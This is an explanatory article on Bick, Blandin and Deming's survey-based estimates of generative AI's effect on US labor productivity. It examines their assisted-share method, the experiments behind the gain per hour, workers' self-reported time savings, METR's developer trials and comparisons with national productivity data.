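# Bick, Blandin and Deming's Estimate of Generative AI's Effect on US Labor Productivity

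## What did the authors calculate, and from what data?

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (September 2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that generative AI could be raising US labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, by between 0.125 and 0.875 percent. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Economists already had experiments in which it sped up particular tasks, but little systematic evidence of how many people used it at work, or for how long, so the three ran a national survey to find out. Bick works at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Blandin at Vanderbilt University and Deming at Harvard.

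Their calculation multiplies two numbers:

assisted share × gain per assisted hour = rise in labor productivity

The assisted share is the percentage of all work hours during which workers were actively using generative AI. The survey put it between 0.5 and 3.5 percent. The gain per assisted hour is the extra output from an hour of work with AI, and here the authors took 25 percent, roughly the median of five earlier studies. That gives:

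- 0.5% × 25% = 0.125%
- 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

The estimated rise in productivity is the share of all work hours in which workers use AI, *s*, times the proportional gain in output during those hours, *g*. If an ordinary hour yields one unit of output and an assisted hour yields 1 + *g*, average output per hour is (1 − *s*) + *s*(1 + *g*) = 1 + *sg*. This assumes that assisted hours would have been worth as much as any others without AI, and that workers put the whole gain into more output. The authors wrote that they multiplied the two numbers "somewhat arbitrarily" and called the calculation "extremely speculative".

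Both results are level effects, meaning one-time rises in productivity compared with a world without generative AI. If an hour of work would have produced $100 without the technology, it would produce about $100.88 with it at the upper estimate. ChatGPT had been on the market for about 21 months when the survey ran. If the whole gain had built up over that time, it would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth at the upper end and 0.07 of a point at the lower. After that, the technology would add nothing more to growth unless people used it more or got more out of each hour of use. The paper's introduction gives the results in "percentage points", which is easy to mistake for a growth rate, but the section with the calculation uses "percent". The authors tentatively suggest that the figures would double within a decade if adoption kept pace with that of personal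 computers and the internet, with no change in intensity of use or in the mix of tasks.

### The survey

The assisted share comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020. The RPS is modeled on the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly labor force survey that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its questions on jobs and hours use the same wording as the CPS where possible, so that researchers can check the two surveys against each other. The Federal Reserve (2026) now uses the RPS as a source on AI adoption, along with a Census Bureau survey of firms and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives.

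The August 2024 wave received 5,014 responses. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, recruited the respondents from a panel of about 15 million people who had signed up to take paid surveys. The authors paid $6.90 for each completed questionnaire, of which the respondent received 30 to 50 percent. The panel is not a random sample of the population, so Qualtrics targeted its invitations to reach set proportions by gender, age, race, education, income, region and a few other traits, with uneven success. People aged 18 to 24 made up 8.1 percent of the sample, compared with 14.9 percent in the CPS, and managers were overrepresented.

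Bick and colleagues corrected for this with a standard procedure called raking, which repeatedly adjusts each respondent's weight until the weighted sample matches the CPS. They matched 48 statistics, with 295 categories in total, including employment status and occupation. Weighting by occupation matters because nearly half of all managers said they used AI at work, so a surplus of managers would have inflated the total. After exclusions, the main figures on work come from 3,216 employed respondents.

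The questions on AI began with a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Respondents who had never heard of it skipped the rest. Those with a job then answered yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", which was modeled on a question about computers that the CPS first included in 1984. Twenty-eight percent of workers said yes. About 24 percent had used it in the past week, and 10.6 percent on every workday.

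Users also reported how long they spent using AI on the days they used it, choosing from three brackets. Among people who used AI for work, 23 percent chose 15 minutes or less, 52 percent chose between 15 minutes and an hour, and 25 percent chose more than an hour.

### From brackets to hours

Nobody in the survey gave a number of hours. Bick and colleagues had to infer it, and they did so twice for each person, once with the smallest amount of use that fitted the answers and once with the largest. Their example is a worker who used AI on some but not all workdays, for 15 to 60 minutes a day. Suppose that this person works 40 hours over five days:

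- At the least, the worker used AI on one day for 15 minutes. That is 0.25 of 40 hours, or 0.6 percent.
- At the most, the worker used AI on four days for 59 minutes each. That is 3.93 of 40 hours, or 9.8 percent.

For one pair of answers, the high figure is thus sixteen times the low one. Across all respondents, the low figures add up to 0.5 percent of work hours and the high figures to 3.5 percent.

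The range therefore reflects how coarse the answer categories are. It is not a confidence interval, which would measure the sampling error from who happened to answer, and the authors don't give one for the assisted share. Sampling error is the smaller problem. With 3,216 workers, the estimate that 24 percent used AI in the past week has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way, before adjusting for the weighting.

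The total is low because 76 percent of workers count as zero hours of use, including people who use AI for their job but had not done so that week. Among workers who had used it that week, the same bounds are very roughly 2 to 14 percent of their hours.

The longest bracket, "more than an hour", has no upper limit, and the authors do not state what limit they assumed when they computed the high figure. Their published answer shares allow a rough reconstruction, if one assumes that every user works five eight-hour days. If "more than an hour" can mean all eight hours, the upper bound is about 7.6 percent of work hours, and the productivity gain is 1.9 percent. An upper bound of 3.5 percent requires a cap a little above two and a half hours. The reconstruction is not exact, since it gives a lower bound of 0.8 percent where the authors have 0.5. But the gap between 3.5 and 7.6 percent is wide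 enough that 3.5 percent looks like a high estimate that depends on an unstated cap, and the true share could have been higher even if everyone answered accurately.

### Who answers an online survey?

Weighting can correct for too few young people or too many managers in the sample, but not for a trait that nobody measured. People who fill in online questionnaires for a couple of dollars may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, schooling and occupation, and so more likely to use AI. In *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, slides on their later work, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) list this kind of selection as the key potential concern about the survey.

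The authors' best reply is a comparison with the Pew Research Center, which drew its sample from a list of postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29 percent in the August and November waves of the RPS. The difference is small, and some of it may be real growth over the six to nine months between the surveys. This is decent evidence that the RPS sample does not greatly over- or underrepresent people who have used ChatGPT. It has less bearing on the productivity estimate, because that depends on hours of use at work, which Pew's figure does not measure.

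They also placed their AI questions in a second online survey, the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which recruits through a different company. In December 2024, 27.1 percent of workers in that survey used generative AI for their job, against 26.5 percent in the RPS. Daily use at work was more than a quarter lower in the second survey, at 6.6 percent against 9.0 percent, though the authors describe the results as very similar both overall and by frequency of use. The gap matters because daily users account for more than half of the assisted hours at both ends of the August range (again by rough reconstruction). Both surveys also recruit online, so both could over-represent technology-minded people, and comparing them would not reveal it.

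### How the assisted share changed

The range of 0.5 to 3.5 percent changed with the November 2024 wave, when the authors split the vaguest answer categories. "Some but not all workdays" became one day or more than one day, and "more than an hour" became one to four hours or more than four. If the worker in the example now reports more than one day, he or she must have used AI on at least two, so the low figure for that person doubles to 1.3 percent of hours. The high figure stays at about 10 percent.

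Bick and colleagues used these categories in their February 2025 revision and estimated an assisted share of 1.3 to 5.4 percent. The share of workers who had used AI in the past week was 21.7 percent in November, somewhat below the August figure, so the higher range comes from better measurement of how long people used it. About 8 percent of users picked "more than four hours" a day, which suggests that a cap near two and a half hours would have been too low for a fair number of people in August. The new top bracket is also open-ended, and the authors again do not state a cap.

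A June 2025 draft by Bick, Blandin and Deming still gave the range as 1 to 5 percent. By the revision of October 27, 2025, the abstract of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gave 1 to 7 percent, and the version published in *Management Science* has the same numbers. The table compares the versions. Its last column applies the original 25 percent throughout, although the authors did that only in the first version and later based their productivity estimate on the time workers said they had saved.

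| Version | Survey data | Workers who used AI in the past week | Assisted share | Assisted share × 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | August 2024 | 24% | 0.5–3.5% | 0.125–0.875% |
| February 2025 | November 2024 | 21.7% | 1.3–5.4% | 0.3–1.4% |
| October 2025 and *Management Science* | Late 2024, revised | 27% | 1–7% | 0.25–1.75% |

The top of the range probably moved from 5 to 7 percent because the 2024 results were revised; the surveys were still those of 2024. A note at the head of the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a blog post by the three authors, directs readers to the revised results and attributes the revision to "a change in the sequencing of survey questions". The note does not mention the range for hours, so the connection is an inference, but the arithmetic mostly supports it. In November 2024, people who had used AI in the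 past week spent between 6.0 and 24.9 percent of their hours with it. If they make up 27 percent of workers instead of 21.7, the high figure for the whole workforce rises from 5.4 to 6.7 percent, which rounds to 7. The low figure rises to 1.6 percent, which fits less well because it rounds to 2 and the abstract has 1.

The revision also raised the estimated share of adults who use generative AI. The original paper put it at 39.4 percent in August 2024. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) reports a rise of 10 percentage points in twelve months to 54.6 percent, which implies a starting point near 45 percent. For use at work in the past week, the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024, compared with 24 percent in the original paper. That four-point difference is well beyond the sampling margin of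 about 1.5 points. It also makes the comparison with Pew harder to rely on, because the authors first made that comparison with the older numbers. If reported ChatGPT use rose in the revision as well, the RPS figure is now more than two points above Pew's, although the 2025 slides of Bick and colleagues still describe the RPS's ChatGPT figures as consistent with other evidence.

The FRED Blog also reports the assisted share as a single number instead of a range. The revised series starts at 4.1 percent in the second half of 2024, above the first paper's upper bound of 3.5 percent, and reaches 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

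## Is 25 percent a fair figure for the gain per assisted hour?

The 25 percent figure that Bick and colleagues took from five earlier studies understates the gains those studies found. Three of the five report the percentage of time saved on a task, which is always smaller than the corresponding percentage rise in output per hour. When all five results are expressed as output per hour, the median gain is about 33 percent. It is much less certain whether either figure describes an ordinary hour of AI use in an American workplace.

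### The five studies

The highest figure, 56 percent, comes from the smallest study. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Forty-five of them, chosen at random, had GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Thirty-five people in each group finished, in an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a cut of 55.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 21 to 89 percent). Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The code had to pass twelve automatic tests, but the researchers did not otherwise examine its quality.

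The 40 percent figure for writing is also a cut in time. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, and a random half got access to ChatGPT before the second task. On that task, those with access took 11 minutes less than the 27-minute average for those without it. Graders who did not know which group a text came from also rated the ChatGPT group's work 18 percent higher.

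For consulting, Bick and colleagues cite "about 25 percent" from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked through 18 questions on launching a new shoe, from brainstorming to drafting a press release. The researchers randomly assigned them to use no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. Everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so the researchers measured speed by the time taken to reach the last question. Consultants without AI needed 84 minutes. Those with GPT-4 alone needed 27.6 percent less time, and those who also had the introduction needed 22.5 percent less, an average of 25.1 percent.

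The other two studies measured people's output in their real jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines randomized trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. (Bick and colleagues mention only the manufacturer.) The companies gave some developers access to Copilot weeks or months before the others. Developers who used it completed 26 percent more pull requests a week. A pull request is a finished change to the code that a colleague reviews. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 46 percent.

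In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents at a software company. With a tool that follows their chats with customers and suggests replies, the agents resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average, and novices resolved 34 percent more. In the version published in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 15 percent.

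This last study was not randomized. The company introduced the tool to different agents at different times, and the economists compared agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The introduction to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* is therefore wrong to call all five studies randomized, though the section with the calculation accurately calls them "experimental or quasi-experimental".

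### From time saved to output per hour

If a task that used to take an hour now takes 36 minutes, the time has fallen by 40 percent, but output per hour has risen by 67 percent, because the worker can now do 60/36 = 1.67 of these tasks in an hour. In general, cutting the time by a proportion *c* raises output per hour by 1/(1 − *c*) − 1. The productivity formula requires the rise in output per hour, because the assisted share is measured in the hours people actually spent with AI, after any saving.

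| Study | Work | What the study measured | Figure cited | Rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer support | Issues resolved per hour | 14% | 14% |
| Cui and colleagues | Software development | Pull requests per week | 26% | 26%, if hours did not change |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Consulting tasks | Time taken | 25% | 33% |
| Noy and Zhang | Writing tasks | Time taken | 40% | 67% |
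| Peng and colleagues | One coding task | Time taken | 56% | 126% |

The median of the figures as cited is 26 percent, which Bick, Blandin and Deming rounded to about 25. After conversion, the median is 33 percent. With the original assisted share of 0.5 to 3.5 percent, the rise in labor productivity becomes roughly 0.17 to 1.2 percent instead of 0.125 to 0.875. Bick and colleagues did not publish this recalculation.

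A median of five very different numbers can change a lot depending on which ones are included. The customer support figure alone would give an estimated productivity gain of 0.07 to 0.49 percent, while the coding task alone would give 0.63 to 4.4 percent.

The two lowest figures are probably also too low for this purpose. The formula needs the gain per hour of active use, but these figures are averages over all the working time of people who had the tool, including hours when they didn't use it. If the developers used Copilot in half of their hours and all the extra output came from that half, the gain per assisted hour would be 52 percent instead of 26. Neither study reports hours of active use, so nobody can make this correction properly.

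### Do the gains carry over to ordinary work?

The researchers picked tasks that suited AI. Noy and Zhang list this among the limits of their experiment and expect somewhat smaller gains in the real economy. Their tasks called for clear, fairly generic writing, fit into a short prompt, and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. In the version of the consulting study published in 2026, Dell'Acqua and colleagues explain that they tested the shoe questions beforehand to confirm that AI could answer them well from simple prompts.

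The 25 percent applies only to hours in which workers had decided to use AI, and they presumably use it mostly where they expect it to help. The selection of tasks in the experiments therefore resembles, at least roughly, the selection that workers make for themselves. It would be a serious flaw if the figure applied to all work. Bick and colleagues write that workers and firms probably start with the most productive uses, which suggests diminishing returns as use expands, although the technology may also become better and more widely applicable. They also caution that the calculation assumes results from small studies hold elsewhere.

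Workers do not always choose well, though. The other half of the consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Without AI, 84 percent of consultants found the right answer, compared with 71 percent of those given GPT-4 alone and 60 percent of those given GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts. The two AI groups were 18 and 30 percent faster, respectively, but produced only about 2 percent more correct answers per hour. Even this comparison favors AI, because it counts a wrong recommendation to a client as worthless rather than harmful. Graders also found the recommendations written with AI more coherent, even when they were wrong, which would not make errors easier to catch.

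On tasks that suited AI, though, quality rose by 18 percent in the writing experiment and by 32 percent in the published version of the consulting experiment. The 25 percent figure doesn't include these changes in quality. It is hard to say how much it should adjust for them, because a 32 percent higher grade does not make a press release worth 32 percent more.

Much AI use falls outside what the five studies tested. Among people in the August 2024 survey who had used AI at work in the past week, 57 percent used it for writing and 42 percent for coding, which the studies cover reasonably well. But 49 percent used it to search for information, 48 percent to get detailed instructions and 46 percent for administrative tasks, and no study in the list isolates those uses. None of the studies included nurses, teachers or construction workers, although 22 percent of blue-collar workers said they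 used generative AI for their job.

There is little evidence from outside the office. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Kanazawa and others, in which a tool that suggests routes to taxi drivers cut the time they spent looking for customers by 5 percent. That tool is not generative AI, so the result has little bearing on the 25 percent figure.

### Later field experiments

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest trial of AI in office work so far, covering 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds AI into email, documents and video meetings, and decided for themselves how to use it. The firms kept the groups separate for six months. Workers with a license used it in 41 percent of weeks on average, and firm averages ranged from 6 to 75 percent.

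People offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. The researchers estimate that those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent of the time workers had previously spent on email. There was weaker evidence that they finished documents 5 to 25 percent faster, measured from creation to completion and not in hours of work. Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings.

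If regular users got through the same email in 31 percent less time, they handled 45 percent more of it per hour. That is more than 25 percent, but the comparison has two problems. The first is measurement. A January 2025 paper by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, on more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, found a saving of only half an hour a week in reading email. The later paper counts blocks of email time, and a block generally stays open until about 15 minutes pass without a new message. Copilot users also began to do their email in more concentrated blocks, so some of the 3.6 hours saved may reflect fewer interruptions rather than less work.

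The formula also counts all saved time as extra output, but this trial does not show that people used the time they saved to produce more. The number of documents they wrote did not clearly rise. They had longer stretches of uninterrupted time, about four hours more a week, but the researchers could not see the content of anyone's work, so they could not tell what people produced in that time.

Dillon and colleagues also suggest why gains in experiments may not carry over to the workplace. A participant in an experiment has one task and a tool that suits it. At work, people have to find out where the tool helps, and larger gains often require a firm to reorganize who does what. Workers in the trial changed what they could change alone, such as email, but not what depended on colleagues. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025), which draws on a review of the experiments,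 similarly concludes that gains depend on how well the tool fits the task and on whether users can judge its output.

People in the same job use the same AI tool differently. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the highest-performing fifth. The average gain therefore depends on who uses the tool as well as on what it can do. The gain can also be negative. The research organization METR found in a 2025 trial that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI.

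For the chatbots and coding assistants of 2024, 25 percent seems a reasonable guess. It is the 33 percent from the experiments, reduced to allow for the difficulties of real work, although Bick, Blandin and Deming did not derive it that way. The size of the reduction is a matter of judgment, because none of these field experiments measured output per hour of active use across ordinary jobs. Microsoft employs researchers who worked on the Peng, Cui and Dillon studies and sells the tools they tested.

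### Why agents strain the formula

All of this evidence concerns software that helps while a person works. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps largely by itself, and the person may be doing something else in the meantime. Suppose that a worker with a 40-hour week spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, which then does work that would have taken the worker four hours:

- The assisted share is 10 minutes out of 40 hours, or 0.4 percent.
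- The worker produces 39 hours and 50 minutes' worth of ordinary work plus four hours' worth from the agent, which is 9.6 percent more than before.
- The gain per assisted hour is therefore 2,300 percent.

With a gain of 25 percent, the formula would put the rise in this worker's output at 0.1 percent, about a ninetieth of the true figure. The formula still works in principle, but only if someone knows that the gain is 2,300 percent. The gain per assisted hour also depends on how the worker answers the survey. A worker who counts the whole time the agent was running would report four hours of use, or 10 percent of the week, and the gain would drop to just under 100 percent. The survey's questions date from a time when this ambiguity hardly mattered.

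A few assisted hours with very large gains can greatly raise the average. If one assisted hour in fifty had a gain of 2,300 percent and the other forty-nine had gains of 25 percent, the average would be about 70 percent, nearly three times the figure Bick and colleagues used.

Gains of this size do occur in software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how he moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from another programming language to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Nobody measured how long the job would have taken by hand. If it would have taken one engineer a year of 250 working days, output per day rose about 23-fold. This case is not typical, because the old program shows what the new one should do, which makes mistakes much easier to find than in most work. An agent's four hours of work add four hours of output only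 if the result is right, someone wanted it, and checking it does not use up the time saved.

For their later estimates, Bick and colleagues asked workers how much longer their work would have taken without AI. In principle, this avoids the problem of counting assisted hours.

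## What did workers say when asked how much time they saved?

In the February 2025 revision of their paper, Bick and colleagues replaced the borrowed 25 percent figure with estimates from workers themselves. The November 2024 survey asked people who used generative AI for their job to imagine the previous week without it and say how many "additional hours of work" they would have needed to get the same amount done.

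Among those who had used AI that week, 33 percent chose an hour or less, 26 percent two hours, 20 percent three hours and 20 percent four hours or more. A third of daily users chose four hours or more, compared with 11.5 percent of people who had used AI on a single day. Bick, Blandin and Deming divided each person's reported savings by the hours they had worked. The average was 5.4 percent for users, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, and 1.4 percent for all workers, counting non-users as zero.

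Workers could not report that AI had slowed them down, because the lowest answer choice was a saving of an hour or less. The highest was "four hours or more," and the published shares give an average of 2.2 hours only if that choice counts as roughly four. If the workers who chose it had saved eight hours on average, the saving across all workers would have been close to 2 percent. Counting the top choice as four hours matters most for people who hand whole tasks to an AI agent, since someone who saves 20 hours a week counts about the same as someone who saves four.

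### From hours saved to output

Bick, Blandin and Deming converted saved hours into output by assuming that workers use all the time they save to produce more in the same job. They also gave more weight to the hours of better-paid workers, because in a competitive labor market the hourly wage reflects the value of an hour's work. Suppose one person earns $60 an hour, another earns $20, and each works 40 hours. If the first saves two hours and the second saves none, together they save 2.5 percent of their hours but 3.75 percent of the value of those hours.

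The calculation for the whole economy is:

rise in output ≈ labor share × (wage × hours saved) ÷ (wage × hours worked)

where each product in parentheses is a sum over all workers. AI users earn more than average, so the wage weights raise the saving from 1.4 to 1.9 percent.

The labor share comes in because saved hours act like extra labor, while the amount of capital (machines, buildings and software) stays the same. In the standard production function that the authors use, 1 percent more labor with unchanged capital raises output by the labor share, which is less than 1 percent. They took a share of 0.57 from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had adjusted it for exposure to AI:

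0.57 × 1.9% = 1.1%

Actual hours worked don't change in the model, so output per hour also rises by 1.1 percent. The paper also calls the 1.9 percent a rise in labor productivity, but in this model output would rise that much only if capital grew by 1.9 percent too. The 2024 calculation used neither wage weights nor a labor share, so its 0.125 to 0.875 percent is most comparable to the 1.4 percent, which also uses neither.

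Bick, Blandin and Deming then worked backwards to the gain per assisted hour. They took the midpoint between the low and high estimates of each person's AI use, weighted it by wages, and got an assisted share of 5.7 percent. Dividing 1.9 by 5.7 gives 33 percent. They note that this is close to the average of 27 percent in several experiments. It also happens to equal the median of the five original studies after conversion to output per hour.

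The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 33 percent depends heavily on using the midpoint of the range for the share of hours assisted by AI. Without wage weights, a saving of 1.4 percent is 26 percent per assisted hour if the assisted share was 5.4 percent, the top of the range at the time, and 108 percent if it was 1.3 percent, the bottom. The breakdown by occupation gives figures lower than 33 percent. According to the St. Louis Fed, workers in computer and mathematical jobs used AI in nearly 12 percent of their hours and saved 2.5 percent, a gain of about 21 percent per assisted hour. Workers in personal services used it in 1.3 percent of their hours and saved 0.4 percent, a gain of about 31 percent. Across occupations, 10 extra percentage points of AI use went with only 1.7 extra points of time saved, which may mean that returns diminish as people use AI for more of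 their work.

### The estimates for 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming reported in a St. Louis Fed post that workers were saving 1.6 percent of all work hours. Using the same kind of model, they estimated that these savings had raised labor productivity by up to 1.3 percent since the introduction of ChatGPT.

Time savings have mostly kept rising. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly series in the St. Louis Fed's online database, starts at 1.41 percent in the fourth quarter of 2024 and reaches 2.17 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The table lists these savings alongside the assisted share from the FRED Blog and adds one more quarter from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which Bick, Blandin and Deming run.

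| Survey | Hours assisted | Hours saved | Saved ÷ assisted | Assisted × 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 4.1% | 1.4% | 34% | 1.0% |
| May 2026 | 6.3% | 2.2% | 34% | 1.6% |
| August 2026 | 5.3% | 2.1% | 40% | 1.3% |

With the original 25 percent, the May 2026 figures would give a productivity gain of 1.6 percent. Workers' own answers give time savings of 2.2 percent of hours, before any adjustment. In both published estimates, the productivity gain was about 0.8 times the share of hours saved (1.1 from 1.4, and 1.3 from 1.6). At that ratio, saving 2.2 percent of hours gives a productivity gain of about 1.7 percent. The old and new methods give similar results, but only because the labor share offsets most of the difference.

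Hours assisted by AI and hours saved both grew by about 54 percent up to May 2026. Workers used AI more but did not report saving more time per hour of use, even though the tools had improved a great deal. Part of the improvement may not show up in the answers because the top bracket was open-ended.

*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) puts the share of workers who use AI for their job at 45.2 percent in May, and the tracker puts it at 40.5 percent in August. This drop of nearly five points is about twice what sampling error would easily explain. It could be partly seasonal, since the FRED series is not seasonally adjusted and time savings also dipped in the third quarter of 2025.

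In 2024 Bick, Blandin and Deming suggested that their figures would double within a decade if adoption followed the path of personal computers and the internet. Time savings have grown much faster than that, and at the pace recorded between late 2024 and August 2026 they would double in about three years. Growth to the 1.6 percent in the table should be measured from the revised late 2024 figure of 1.0 percent, because some of the apparent rise from the original upper bound of 0.875 percent comes from better measurement.

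### Can workers tell how much time they saved?

Such judgments proved inaccurate in their best-known test. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomized trial with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

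Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Outside experts had also predicted savings, of 39 percent among economists and 38 percent among machine learning experts.

The national survey also relies on workers' own estimates of the time they saved. A gain of 33 percent per assisted hour means that an hour of work with AI would have taken about 80 minutes without it. If workers in general misjudged their time by the same proportion as METR's programmers, the work would actually have taken about 54 minutes without AI, so using AI would have added six minutes.

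METR's trial shows that people can feel faster while working more slowly, but an error that large is unlikely across the whole workforce. The programmers in the trial knew their projects extremely well and had to meet high standards for code, which left less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues caution that many causes of the slowdown were specific to this setting. There is also evidence that AI saves time in office work. In the Microsoft Copilot trial by Dillon and colleagues, regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, as measured by software logs. That is more than the 2.2 hours that users reported saving in the national survey, though fewer interruptions may explain part of the drop.

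The follow-up study by METR (2026) was meant to update the results, but AI had become too popular for the experiment to work well. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones took part from August 2025. Tasks with AI took 18 percent less time in the original group and 4 percent less in the new one, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the time saved, because some programmers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit.

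Some participants found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Respondents to the national survey face the same difficulty, and they have to answer for a whole week of mixed work.

Newer tools have probably made the 2025 slowdown out of date. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, randomly assigned participants to one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speedup is a comparison between two AI models, so it can't show how well people judge the time AI saves them compared with working without it.

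By 2026 the typical user probably saves time, but how much is much less certain. No study has checked the survey's answers against measured time across ordinary jobs.

### Does the saved time become output?

Even an accurate report of time saved would not show that anyone produced more. Bick and colleagues warn that workers may spend the saved time on leisure at work, especially if their employers don't know that they can now finish sooner. Workers would be better off, but productivity would not rise. Bick and colleagues cite a study by Kathryn Bonney and others in which only 5.4 percent of firms had formally adopted generative AI by February 2024, far below the share of workers using it. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* also notes that some estimates assume workers put all the saved time to productive use. If workers turned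 only half of it into output, the estimate would fall from 1.1 percent to 0.55 percent.

Evidence from Denmark is consistent with this concern but does not settle it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in eleven occupations about AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. Fortune describes Humlum's research as support for the view that markets have overestimated the productivity gains from AI. However, flat earnings are weak evidence about output, because employers could be keeping the gains. The data on hours are more informative, since they suggest that users did not work shorter days, but either did more work in the same hours or worked less intensely.

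Time saved at one stage of a job may also not lead to a matching increase in finished work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Code still needs review and testing, and somebody has to decide what is worth building. The rise in releases is large, but a programmer who reports the hours saved on writing code could greatly overstate AI's effect on what the company delivers.

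In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) raises another problem with asking how long the same work would have taken, which is that people with AI take on different tasks. One of METR's examples is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand might have taken two days, so the researcher could truthfully report saving two days. But if the dashboard was not worth two days of work, and nobody would have built it without AI, the gain in value is smaller than the gain in speed. METR therefore asked respondents how much more value they created, and distinguished this from how much faster they worked.

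### What national statistics can show

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared their estimate with official data in a November 2025 St. Louis Fed post. US labor productivity grew by 1.43 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, and by 2.16 percent a year from the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to the second quarter of 2025. By then, productivity was 1.89 percentage points above the 2015–2019 trend. Their estimate of AI's effect, up to 1.3 percent, is about two-thirds the size of that gap.

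Bick, Blandin and Deming also found that productivity had sped up more in industries where workers reported larger time savings. The correlation was 0.32, so differences in time savings account for about a tenth of the variation in that speed-up between industries. For each additional percentage point of time saved, productivity growth was 2.7 percentage points higher relative to the industry's trend before the pandemic. Saved time alone can't explain a difference that large, because in the researchers' model an extra 1 percent of labor adds less than 1 percent to output. Industries that use AI heavily probably differ in other ways that also raise productivity. The researchers stress that the correlation "cannot be interpreted as causal".

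Economists elsewhere in the Federal Reserve see a smaller role for AI. The Kansas City Fed found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the change in each industry's contribution to the national total. A small set of industries accounted for most of the gains. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

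The time-savings estimate is compatible with a small effect on growth. Fortune (2026) compares the 1.1 percent gain by late 2024 with overall productivity growth of 1.6 percent in 2023 and 2.3 percent in 2024. The gain built up over about two years, so it amounts to roughly half a percentage point a year.

The time savings workers reported rose from about 1.7 percent of work hours in the third quarter of 2025 to 2.1 percent in August 2026. If the ratio of productivity gains to time savings was the same as in Bick, Blandin and Deming's earlier estimates, this increase would have added about 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth, less than half the difference between growth in 2023 and growth in 2024.

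## How does the estimate compare with those of Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs and others?

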